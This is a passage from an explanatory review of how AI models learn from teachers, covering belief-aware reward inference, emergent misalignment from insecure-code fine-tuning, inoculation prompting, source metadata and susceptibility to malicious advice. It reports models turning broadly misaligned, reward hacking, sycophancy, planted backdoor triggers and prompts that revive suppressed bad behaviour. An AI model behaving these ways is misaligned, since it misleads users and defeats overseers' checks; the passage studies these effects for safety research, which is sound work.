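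Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the rater thought had happened. They describe the AI system's behaviour by a list of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Each feature i has a true strength λᵢ, a strength εᵢ that the rater believes it has, and a reward rᵢ that says how much she cares about it. Then

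true value = Σ λᵢ × rᵢ

rating = Σ εᵢ × rᵢ

A human belief model supplies the features, their true strengths, and the strengths the rater believes they have. The learner infers the rewards from the ratings, then applies them to what really happened.

In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

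| Story | Features | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule-breaking 1, moral 1 | −3 |
| 2 | Non-linear 1, moral 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Scary 1, moral 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Non-linear 3, moral 2 | 4 |

Three times the rating of story 2, minus the rating of story 4, leaves the reward for one moral lesson, 3 − 4 = −1. The other stories then give 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −2 for rule-breaking. Four ratings are enough to predict what Alice would think of any story made from these features.

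Without story 3, nothing in her ratings would depend on scariness, so every possible reward for it would fit. Ambiguity remains whenever some change to the rewards would alter the true value of a behaviour but leave all the ratings the same. Lang and Forré prove that it disappears if the learner can write the true features of every possible behaviour as a weighted sum of the features that the rater believed she saw. Prior knowledge can make up for a missing story. If the learner knew that a child's rewards for scariness and moral lessons always add up to zero, it could infer the 1 for scariness from the −1 for moral lessons, and would need only the other three stories.

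The method becomes more useful when the rater makes mistakes. Suppose she values working code at 2 points and a security hole at −5. She gives a working program 2 because she doesn't notice that it has a hole. If she never notices a hole in any program, the learner can't tell whether she dislikes holes, likes them or doesn't care. But if she notices one in another working program and gives that program −3, the learner can infer from the difference between the two ratings that a hole she notices lowers her rating by 5 points. It can then correct her first rating from 2 to −3, even though she hasn't noticed the hole in that program.

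A literal learner cannot interpret these ratings well, because the two programs have the same true features but very different scores. However, a learner can correct for this only if it knows that she missed the hole in the first program. She might have seen it and not minded, because that program was only a quick prototype. Her rating would be the same in both cases. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, with a false belief in place of a bias.

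Nobody can write down exactly what a real rater believes, so Lang and Forré ask how good an approximate model has to be. In their terms, one belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the other can. If the learner's model covers the rater's true one and leaves no ambiguity, any rewards in it that reproduce her ratings also give the right values for everything else, so the learner doesn't need to know which features she thinks in.

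A richer model is more likely to cover the true one, but it also leaves at least as much ambiguity, and often more. The learner needed four ratings to infer Alice's preferences because there were four features. With 10,000 features that could all vary independently, and no prior information about their rewards, it would need at least 10,000 ratings. A designer who adds features to avoid misreading the rater therefore loses much of the reduction in examples that a teacher model was supposed to provide.

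Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Other researchers have found that simple linear calculations can turn these representations into features that people understand, the kind of translation that covering requires. The proposal is untested. Their theory also treats ratings as exact numbers with no random error, whereas real raters mostly choose between two answers, often inconsistently. Even with a correct model of the raters' beliefs, a machine would therefore need more ratings than the theory suggests.

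## Language models trained on the same data with different stated purposes

Every learner so far used a model of its teacher that a designer wrote down or fitted to data. Developers don't usually give a language model one. But a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing may have learned how people's reasons for writing influence what they write, and this could affect what it learns from new examples. Researchers can test for this by keeping the answers in the training data the same and changing only the apparent reason for them, much as the toy experiment kept the squeaking tube the same and changed why the adult pulled it.

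Most of these tests use fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains a working model on example conversations. Each step slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the example answer more probable after its prompt. The procedure makes no reference to teachers or intentions, and it doesn't specify how the model will respond to prompts unlike those in the examples.

### Insecure code for a class

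Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on coding requests whose answers contained security holes. The user hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't mention them. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

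Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers after rewriting the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers proposed that the request gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing insecure code, while unrequested security holes suggest malice.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and added prompts that resemble the training data. The table combines its results with the original figures for GPT-4o. The ordinary questions are ones like "How do I make a quick buck?"

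| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With prompts that resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, no reason given | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, requested for a good purpose | No broad misalignment | 0.3–0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code, requested for a good purpose | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Secure code | Near zero | Near zero |

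A learner that used only the answers would have learned the same thing from both sets of insecure code. The stated purpose therefore changed what the models learned, although the 7.1% shows that it didn't fully protect GPT-4.1. It also didn't stop the models from learning the narrow habit of writing insecure code when nobody asked for it. Models trained with the good purpose did this about as often as models trained without one.

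### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turns the classroom result into a general method. The developer trains the model on examples with an added instruction that requests the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction when people use the model. The trait should then appear less often than after training on the same answers without the instruction.

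In their simplest experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on answers to maths problems, all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Each training run used one of two instructions. After training with "You always respond in Spanish", the model gave capitalised English answers 75% of the time when a new prompt asked it to be helpful and concise. After training with an instruction to use capitals, it gave Spanish answers in ordinary type 96% of the time. No training example showed either combination. But the first figure fell to 35% when the new prompt didn't ask for concise answers.

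Tan and colleagues then tried the method on emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code and from data about reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Training on harmless answers that express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes some misalignment, and the instruction reduced that too. The models kept the narrow habits they had been trained on. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment in three other models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

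Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same idea in *Inoculation Prompting*. They tested it in four settings and compared the inoculation prompts with unrelated instructions.

| Model | Unwanted habit in the training data | What the inoculation prompt says | What an unrelated prompt says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Code that passes only the test it can see | Write code that fails on other inputs | Don't use the language C# |
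| Llama 3 8B | Higher scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambience | Reviews about ambience are more positive | Reviews about shoe size are more positive |
| Gemma 2B | Agreeing with the user's answer to a maths problem | Behave as if the user's answer is correct | Answer in English |
| Qwen 2 7B | Insulting replies to Reddit posts | Write a very mean reply | Write an English reply |

Most of the inoculation prompts reduced the unwanted habit, and the unrelated prompts did worse in all four settings. On the coding task, models trained with two of the four inoculation prompts solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every training example was a hack. The models presumably learned from the hacks how to follow instructions and write valid code.

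The wording of the instruction matters a lot. Replacing "behave" with "respond" in the maths instruction made it much less effective. Telling the model to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers. Tan and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on insecure code, using two almost identical prompts about writing code for users. Only the prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked.

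They also planted a backdoor, a hidden cue that switches on bad behaviour, using 6,000 insecure answers with a special marker in the request and 6,000 secure answers without it. Telling the model that it was evil did little to prevent the backdoor. Telling it that it was evil only when the request contained an unusual token worked well, even though the statement didn't identify the marker or the bad examples.

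In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured more precisely how little irrelevant prompts help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious advice and scored its answers for evil from 0 to 100. The model scored 91.7 without protection, and rotating three inoculation prompts reduced this to 31.6. With random sentences the score was still 97% of the unprotected score, and with neutral instructions it was 95%. With prompts asking for flattery it averaged 66%, but individual flattery prompts gave scores from 12.1 to 84.0.

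### Training by trial and reward

The model in these experiments learned from answers that someone else had supplied, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used inoculation prompts while a model from the AI company Anthropic learned to exploit flaws in its tasks. Dubiński and colleagues report that emergent misalignment fell by 75–90% and that Anthropic has begun using the method to train its Claude models. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried adding the prompt to attempts the model had already made and then fine-tuning on them, but this did not prevent misalignment.

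Dubiński and colleagues think it may help when the model writes its own training answers with the inoculation prompt present, as in reinforcement learning. They tested part of this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, using the same inoculation prompt throughout. With the prompt included again at test time, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. Reward hacking may also be easier to inoculate against than insecure code because it is less strongly associated with malice.

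Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general permission to exploit a task works well in reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on supplied answers seems to need a prompt that describes the particular hack. But an inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning can lead the model to try more of the unwanted strategies, which then have more chances to earn reward.

### Two explanations

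One explanation is that the prompt provides another reason for the behaviour. When something has two possible causes, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. Suppose 1% of assistants are malicious. A malicious one adds security holes 90% of the time, and an ordinary one does so by accident 1% of the time. After one unrequested hole, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises from 1% to 48%, and after two it is nearly 99%. If the user asked for the hole and both kinds of assistant would comply equally often, the probability stays at 1%. On this account, fine-tuning shifts the model towards a malicious character when the holes are unrequested, but needn't when the user asked for them.

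Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a formula for explaining away. They start from training that rewards several traits at once, while a penalty keeps the model close to where it began. The best result is

log π\*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/τ) × Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here π₀ is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and π\* is the probability after training. Each cᵢ scores how strongly the answer shows trait i, τ is the strength of the penalty, and K(x) is the same for every answer to that prompt. (Bhalla and colleagues write β for τ, but it isn't the β of the Boltzmann choice rule.) An inoculation prompt P for an unwanted trait u should satisfy

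log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ × log c_u(x, y)

where λ is the strength of the prompt's effect. The prompt then supplies some or all of the extra probability that training would otherwise have to add for trait u. Training has to learn only what is left, and this is what remains after the developer removes the prompt.

The other explanation is that the prompt makes the unwanted answers likely before training starts, so fine-tuning changes the model less. This does not require the model to reason about causes or purposes. Suppose a model answers English questions in Spanish 1% of the time, and 99% of the answers in the training data are in Spanish. Without a prompt, training must multiply the odds of Spanish by 9,801 to match the data. If the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" already brings the rate to 90%, the odds need to rise only elevenfold. If the same elevenfold rise carries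 over when the prompt is removed, the model speaks Spanish 10% of the time instead of 99%.

Wichers and colleagues describe this with an equation of their own:

change without the prompt = k × (level in the data − level the prompt already produces)

The number k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. In a test on GPT-4.1 mini covering eight traits, k was usually close to 1. The equation also predicts that a prompt can overshoot. If the instruction produces Spanish 99.9% of the time but the rate in the data is only 99%, training lowers the odds of Spanish, and the model ends up speaking it less than it did at the start.

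The Spanish calculation fits Bhalla and colleagues' formula just as well, because the formula contains probabilities but no term for a purpose. So although they call their method "explaining away", we can't determine from the formula whether the model represents why someone gave an answer, and need experiments to find out.

### Which explanation fits the results

Several results favour the simpler explanation. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt produced the unwanted behaviour before training. In four cases, this correlated with how well the prompt worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts made the malicious training answers easier to predict and nearly eliminated training's push along an internal direction associated with evil. But this can't be the whole mechanism, because the prompts still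 protected the model when the researchers removed that push directly.

Tan and colleagues showed that even a name can work as an inoculation prompt. They first taught a model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers. With "You are Alice" in the training prompts, the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. With an ordinary prompt, it switched to German even as Bob. The name had no such effect on a model that hadn't first learned the connection between Alice and German. It gave no reason for speaking German, but made German likely. (A similar experiment with capitals and Spanish worked well for one name and poorly for the other.)

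In another experiment by Tan and colleagues, a model learned to like owls from lists of numbers written by a model that loved owls. An instruction to hate owls prevented this, but an instruction to love birds didn't. If the model were inferring why the numbers were written, a love of birds should have explained them better than a hatred of owls. Mentioning owls seems to have mattered more than what the prompt said about them, though Tan and colleagues regard these results as preliminary.

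The strongest evidence that a reason isn't necessary comes from *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes how a model behaves but contains no statement of anyone's purpose. They trained the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then attached it and kept it fixed while they trained a second adapter on the main data. Afterward they removed the first adapter. This reduced unwanted traits across nine setups. It also worked for hate speech, where inoculation prompts failed because the model refused to produce any.

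That doesn't prove that prompts work the same way. Grant and colleagues compared prompts with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity during training. One important difference was that steering removed much of a trait the model already had, while prompts removed little. Methods that look similar from the outside can evidently protect a model in different ways.

Some results don't fit the simpler explanation well. None of Wichers and colleagues' prompts made the Qwen 2 coding model hack before training, yet they worked as inoculations. Perhaps the prompts raised the probability of hacking too little to show up in samples, or the model learned to follow them early in training. This model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so it would also be odd to conclude that it understood an instruction's purpose.

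Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of reasons more directly by training DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's wrong trivia answers. In one version, the data included that model's reasoning, which could explain that the user wanted a wrong answer. With the inoculation prompt restored at test time, 3.1% of answers were misaligned after training on this version, compared with 6.3% after training on the same data with the reasoning removed. This is some evidence that a written reason helps. But the rate was 18.4% in an earlier version, in which the other model had not reasoned at all, so most of the improvement didn't depend on DeepSeek-V3.1 seeing the reasons.

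On balance, making the trait likely in advance explains more of the results, though knowing someone's purpose may also contribute. A better experiment would hold the first constant and vary the second. Before training, a researcher could measure how likely each of many prompts makes both insecure code and general malice, then pair prompts with similar scores. One prompt in each pair would give an innocent reason for the code, and the other would give no reason, perhaps only a name that the model already connects with such code. If both prompts protected the model equally well, the reason would add no protection of its own. The test questions should come with prompts unlike both training prompts, since any change of prompt can weaken a learned habit.

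### Whose purpose the model might be inferring

Even if the innocent reason explains the result, the model might not be inferring what its developers want. The purpose stated in the classroom data is the user's. It explains why the assistant wrote insecure code, but not why a developer chose that conversation for training. The developer is the model's teacher, and the data doesn't describe her goals.

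Inoculation prompts are even further from stating those goals. A developer who writes "You are a malicious, evil assistant" wants the opposite. If a model took the instruction as a sign of what she wanted, it should have become more malicious in general, or at best inferred that she wanted malice on request. A member of the project, commenting on the post *Inoculation prompting*, says the original theory was about matching the instructions to the behaviour that training rewards. This person now thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a bad character.

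The developer also has to know which trait to request, as Wichers and colleagues acknowledge. She has already worked out what is wrong with the examples, so the model doesn't have to. A closer test of inverse social learning would tell the model only how the examples came about, for instance that they passed an automatic checker that often misses security holes. The model would then have to infer that the developer doesn't want the holes. Measuring how many clean examples such a description could replace would be equally useful.

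What the classroom experiment does show is that a model can learn different things from identical answers, depending on the request that preceded them. A learner needs that kind of sensitivity to use a teacher's reasons, but it could have it without any idea of what a teacher is. (Developers can also attach labels that tell a model where a text came from.)

### When the behaviour comes back

A model trained with an inoculation prompt still learns the unwanted behaviour, and Dubiński and colleagues found that other prompts can bring it out. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then told it that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". It gave misaligned answers, although the same instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

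A second experiment trained a model on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions had an unusual format that the tests also used. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions of the model gave that name 1% of the time or less in tests without the instruction. Adding the instruction to the tests raised the figure to nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought out the persona, as did "When roleplaying, be funny!" in some versions. An inoculation prompt about well-known people of the twentieth century worked much better, and only very similar prompts brought out the persona.

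Using an invented word in the inoculation prompts doesn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model a made-up token that marked a kind of quarantine, then used it in those prompts. Ordinary prompts about quarantine still raised a measure of misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51, and prompts about simulations raised it to 0.43. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that revive a behaviour most strongly tend to put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This similarity predicts how strongly a prompt revives the behaviour better than the prompt's wording does. It might help developers search for dangerous prompts, though the evidence is only a correlation.

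Developers could easily miss the problem because they usually test models with ordinary questions. The problem also occurs without inoculation. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 25% of the time when asked to answer as a piece of Python text.

### Losing wanted habits, and some remedies

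A model can also learn to show what it picked up from the examples, good and bad, only when it sees the prompt used in training. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this in seven setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. In one, they trained a model on playful answers in French, wanting it to learn the French but not the playfulness. A fixed inoculation prompt for playfulness suppressed both. In several setups, even prompts with irrelevant facts about honey or Venus suppressed some traits. They conclude that some of inoculation's apparent success comes from changing the prompt between training and testing, but that most of it is genuine when the method works well. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

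These results seem to conflict with those of Grant and colleagues, who found that random sentences did almost nothing. But Grant and colleagues also found that changing the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, removed most of the evil that remained after inoculation. How much an irrelevant prompt appears to help therefore depends partly on how closely the test conversations resemble the training ones.

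Inoculation can also suppress a bad answer without teaching the model a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* studies models that agree with users' false claims, a habit related to pleasing the people who rate them. On a maths test redesigned to prevent shortcuts, inoculation rarely led models to reject the false claim and give the right answer. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to produce the unwanted behaviour on request.

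One remedy is to reword the inoculation prompt thousands of times, so that the model can't tie everything it learns to one fixed sentence. In Riché and Warncke's experiment, this restored the French and increased playfulness only slightly, but in most of their other setups the unwanted trait came back too. Grant and colleagues saw the same problem when rotating just three prompts, which reduced a flattery score from 94.1 to 41.1, while single prompts reduced it to an average of 5.6. Adapters, another option, caused fewer and weaker surprise triggers than prompts did, but the version that suppressed unwanted traits best also lost more of the wanted ones.

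Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, instead left the inoculation prompt off a few clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In their main tests, 5% of the examples were clean. They repeated these until they made up a quarter of the training data, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and used the inoculation prompt for everything else. Across six setups, models trained this way kept more of the wanted trait on average than models trained with every example inoculated, and in all six they showed the unwanted trait less often under unrelated prompts. Repeating the 5% reduced the unwanted trait under those prompts about as much as using 25% or 50% different clean examples without repetition.

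The unwanted trait still appeared when someone used the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues could reduce this effect by replacing up to half of the inoculated answers with clean ones, or by training the model to show the trait mainly when the prompt included a password. Inoculating a clean example by mistake did little harm, but treating a bad example as clean made the trait leak much more, so inoculating is safer when a developer is unsure about an example.

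## Language models that learn whom to believe

Instead of using an inoculation prompt to tell a model how to behave during training, a developer can tell it where each training text came from and let it learn how reliable each source is. People routinely read a line about Apple's chief executive differently in a biography than on a joke forum. A language model is normally trained on both texts with no indication of where they came from.

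Researchers have used two methods to test whether models can use this kind of information. Some add it to the training data and measure what the model learns. Others describe a source in a prompt and measure how much an already trained model relies on that source.

### Web addresses in the training data

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the address of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They left the addresses out for the last tenth of training because people would use the finished model without them. They call this method Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown. The cooldown is essential, because a model that saw addresses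 until the end averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests that didn't include them.

With the cooldown, a model with 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model scored 55.7% after training on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. The method also helped at the other sizes tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. But this estimate of the reduction depends on a one-point difference between single training runs, and some test scores fell.

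To test whether the model benefits from knowing what kind of site Wikipedia is, Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, using the same string for every document from that site. The model again scored 56.7%. Short topic labels such as "technology leader biography", which describe a text's content but not its author, did almost as well, at 56.6%. Keeping only the ending of each address, such as "org", halved the gain. Grouping similar texts therefore seems to be enough, without any information about what the writers wanted.

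The results with random strings aren't conclusive, because a string can acquire a meaning during training if the texts that follow it are consistently accurate or consistently silly. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups deserve more attention, or may simply get better at organising what it learns. A model trained with real addresses answered 60.9% of a set of commonsense questions correctly with a trivia site's address in front, but 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. This shows that the model had linked each address to a kind of text, but not that it had learned more from the better sites.

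### When labels get in the way

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that labels can also do harm. They invented 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules, and trained small models on sentences from all of them. A label before a sentence could reveal one, three or all five choices. Half the training sentences had labels, and the test sentences had none. Each model had to complete a sentence from its opening tokens, and the table shows how often the result was grammatical.

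| Choices revealed by the labels | 5 opening tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

To explain this, Higuchi and colleagues split the model's task in two:

P(rest | opening) = Σ P(rest | opening, label) × P(label | opening)

The sum runs over all possible labels. Training with labels gives a model good practice at the first factor, continuing a sentence when the grammar is given, but less at the second, working out the grammar from the opening. A long opening makes the grammar obvious, so the practice with labels helps. After five tokens the grammar is still hard to identify, and the model makes mistakes. Higuchi and colleagues also tried to read the grammar from the models' internal activity at that point, but did no better than chance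 with the more detailed labels.

The explanation seems incomplete, because the models trained with labels predicted the next token just as accurately as the others, even near the start of a sentence. They did worse only when they had to write the rest of the sentence. This weakness is still a reason for caution about the web addresses. Gao and colleagues mostly made their prompts long by putting five worked examples before each test question, so a problem with short prompts might not show up in their averages.

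### Tags with a track record

Neither experiment tests whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed a test for this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first published in 2023). They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases. A definition gives a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags are also random strings, so at the start nothing in a tag indicates how reliable it is.

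1. In the first stage, the model trains on definitions and on questions about the aliases. For 1,000 people the definitions carry a reliable tag, and the answers fit them. If the definition says that xyz is Cleopatra, the answers say that xyz was a queen. For another 1,000 the definitions carry an unreliable tag, and the answers contradict them.
2. In the second stage, the model trains only on definitions of new aliases, 320 with each tag. It sees no questions about these aliases.
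3. The researchers then ask about the new aliases and count the answers that fit the definitions.

A model with 2.8 billion parameters gave more fitting answers for aliases with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the difference over 20 repetitions with fresh tags and aliases, and describe it as small but significant. The second stage did not reward the model for treating the tags differently, and the model learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second.

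The tags were always accurate in the first stage, so an ideal learner would have relied on them much more, accepting every new definition with the reliable tag and rejecting every one with the unreliable tag.

The gap was wider when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. But on that test, definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen, worked even better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, but that wouldn't explain why the reliable tag did worse than the new one. When they trained the model on the data from both stages together, the reliable tag did better.

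They also varied how well the tags predicted the truth. When the tags were right half the time, the model ignored them. When they were right 95% of the time, it absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one, even though the answers in its own training data showed which were false. The pedagogical robot on the lawn made a similar mistake.

The effect also appeared in several other language models. In the main family tested, it became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. Weak versions appeared in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles and in an image classifier. All of these tests used artificial data. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes a related result by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a special token in front of biographies helped a model memorise them. But those biographies were useful because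 the same people came up often, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn which sources tell the truth.

One of two mechanisms that Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider depends on how each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. In the first stage, it helps if the push from a definition also moves the answers to related questions toward that definition when the definition is reliable, but it hurts when the definition is unreliable. Training may therefore settle at a point where the pushes from definitions and their related questions line up more for the reliable tag, so that each new definition with that tag changes more answers. The researchers measured the pushes and found this difference, even for definitions the model hadn't yet trained on. The effect also faded when each training step averaged over more examples, as this account predicts, but the model's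 performance on everything else fell too.

The other possibility is that the model stores definitions with different tags in different places and learns to retrieve mainly from one of them. When the model answered a question, the researchers couldn't tell from its internal activity which tag the definition had carried. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation. Neither mechanism requires the model to represent why a source is right or wrong.

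### Advice from people with something to gain

A track record is only one reason to trust or doubt someone. A salesperson we have never met has no record with us, but we know about the commission. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, give a model of how a listener should handle this. The speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

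Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker chooses what to say by the Boltzmann choice rule, assuming the listener will take it literally. A vigilant listener then works backwards from what the speaker said, using Bayes' rule. This is one round of a pedagogical learner's reasoning, except that the teacher may be selfish.

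Suppose a product is equally likely to gain or lose the listener 1 point, a literal listener buys it only if the speaker recommends it, and β is 2. The table shows how confident a vigilant listener should be that a recommended product is good.

| Speaker | No commission | Commission worth 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance (λ = 0.5) | 73% | 51% |
| Close friend (λ = 0.9) | 86% | 78% |

The commission makes the acquaintance's advice almost worthless, because the acquaintance would recommend the product whether or not it was good. It matters less for the friend, who wouldn't sell her something bad for that commission.

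Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, used this model as a benchmark. They gave language models recommendations about finance, property and medicine from 16 speakers, one for each combination of four levels of closeness to the listener and four levels of payment. For models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, trust in the speakers correlated with people's trust at above 0.9 and with the benchmark at above 0.78. Models trained to reason at length did worse, at 0.64 to 0.87 with people and 0.32 to 0.72 with the benchmark. Correlation measures only whether trust varies across speakers in the same pattern, so a model that trusted everyone too much could still score well.

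In another test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture, then saw another player's number. Both models changed their estimates less when the other player had offered the number as advice than when the models had secretly seen that player's real answer. They also changed their estimates less when the players were competing. People make the same distinction. But asking the models to reason step by step made them more suggestible. In three of four conditions they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, while people moved about 35% of the way.

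The models did much worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues showed them transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and asked about the product's quality and the speaker's intentions and incentives. The correlation between the models' answers and the benchmark fell below 0.2. Prompting the models to consider the speaker's motives raised it substantially, so part of the problem was that they overlooked those motives among the other details.

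In *Beyond Skepticism*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) adapted these tests to translation lessons, with tutors in place of salespeople. They report that a prompt based on a Bayesian model of the tutor raised GPT-4o's correlation with people's judgements from 0.943 to 0.958. These figures deserve little weight, because the scores they give for existing models match the ranges that Wu and colleagues had found on different material, which would be a surprising coincidence. They also treat a model as more rational if it learns less from a tutor's deliberate correction than from an answer it overhears. That makes sense if the tutor is a rival, but a student whose tutor wants her to learn should usually give the correction at least as much weight, as the Paris resident did with Madeleine's nod.

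More recent models may underestimate selfish and malicious motives. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked five models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemma 4 12B, why a doctor had reported a colleague's fraud. All five attributed less self-interest and less desire to harm the colleague to him than people did. In a similar story where respondents explained the act in their own words, a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues appeared in 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers but in at most 1% of Gemma's. After the researchers added a sentence giving the whistleblower a grudge, such a wish appeared in 55% to 93% of Gemma's answers.

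Wu and Shi looked for these motives in Gemma's internal activity and found little sign of them there either, so the model probably hadn't represented a suspicion that it left out of its answers. A model like this can recognise a bad motive that the text points to, but might miss one that a person would suspect unprompted. The evidence comes from stories about whistleblowers, though, and doesn't show that such a model would trust a salesperson too much.

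### Spotting bad advice and following it anyway

A model can answer questions about a source correctly and still not act on those answers. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best deal among listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that actually fixed a security flaw. Another language model, which knew the right answer, gave them either helpful or malicious advice.

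Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. Skill at the task gave little protection against malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 percentage points in web navigation but only 10 in choosing code. A model that follows all advice gains 20 points from a helpful adviser and loses 41 to a malicious one, so following all advice raises its average success only if more than two thirds of advisers are helpful.

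When asked, the models could often tell malicious advice from helpful advice. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average rating was −0.47 for actions recommended by malicious advisers and 0.54 for those recommended by helpful ones. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can judge the advice but trust the adviser naively.

They tried two remedies. The first was a sentence warning that the advice might be manipulative. The second, which they call a vigilance harness, is a program that separately asks the model what the adviser recommends, how good that action is, and what the model would do without advice. The program uses the model's rating of the action to update an estimate of how useful the adviser is, and follows the advice only if this estimate exceeds the model's usual success rate.

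| Adviser | No remedy | Warning | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 31% | 49% | 67% |
| Helpful | 91% | 76% | 74% |

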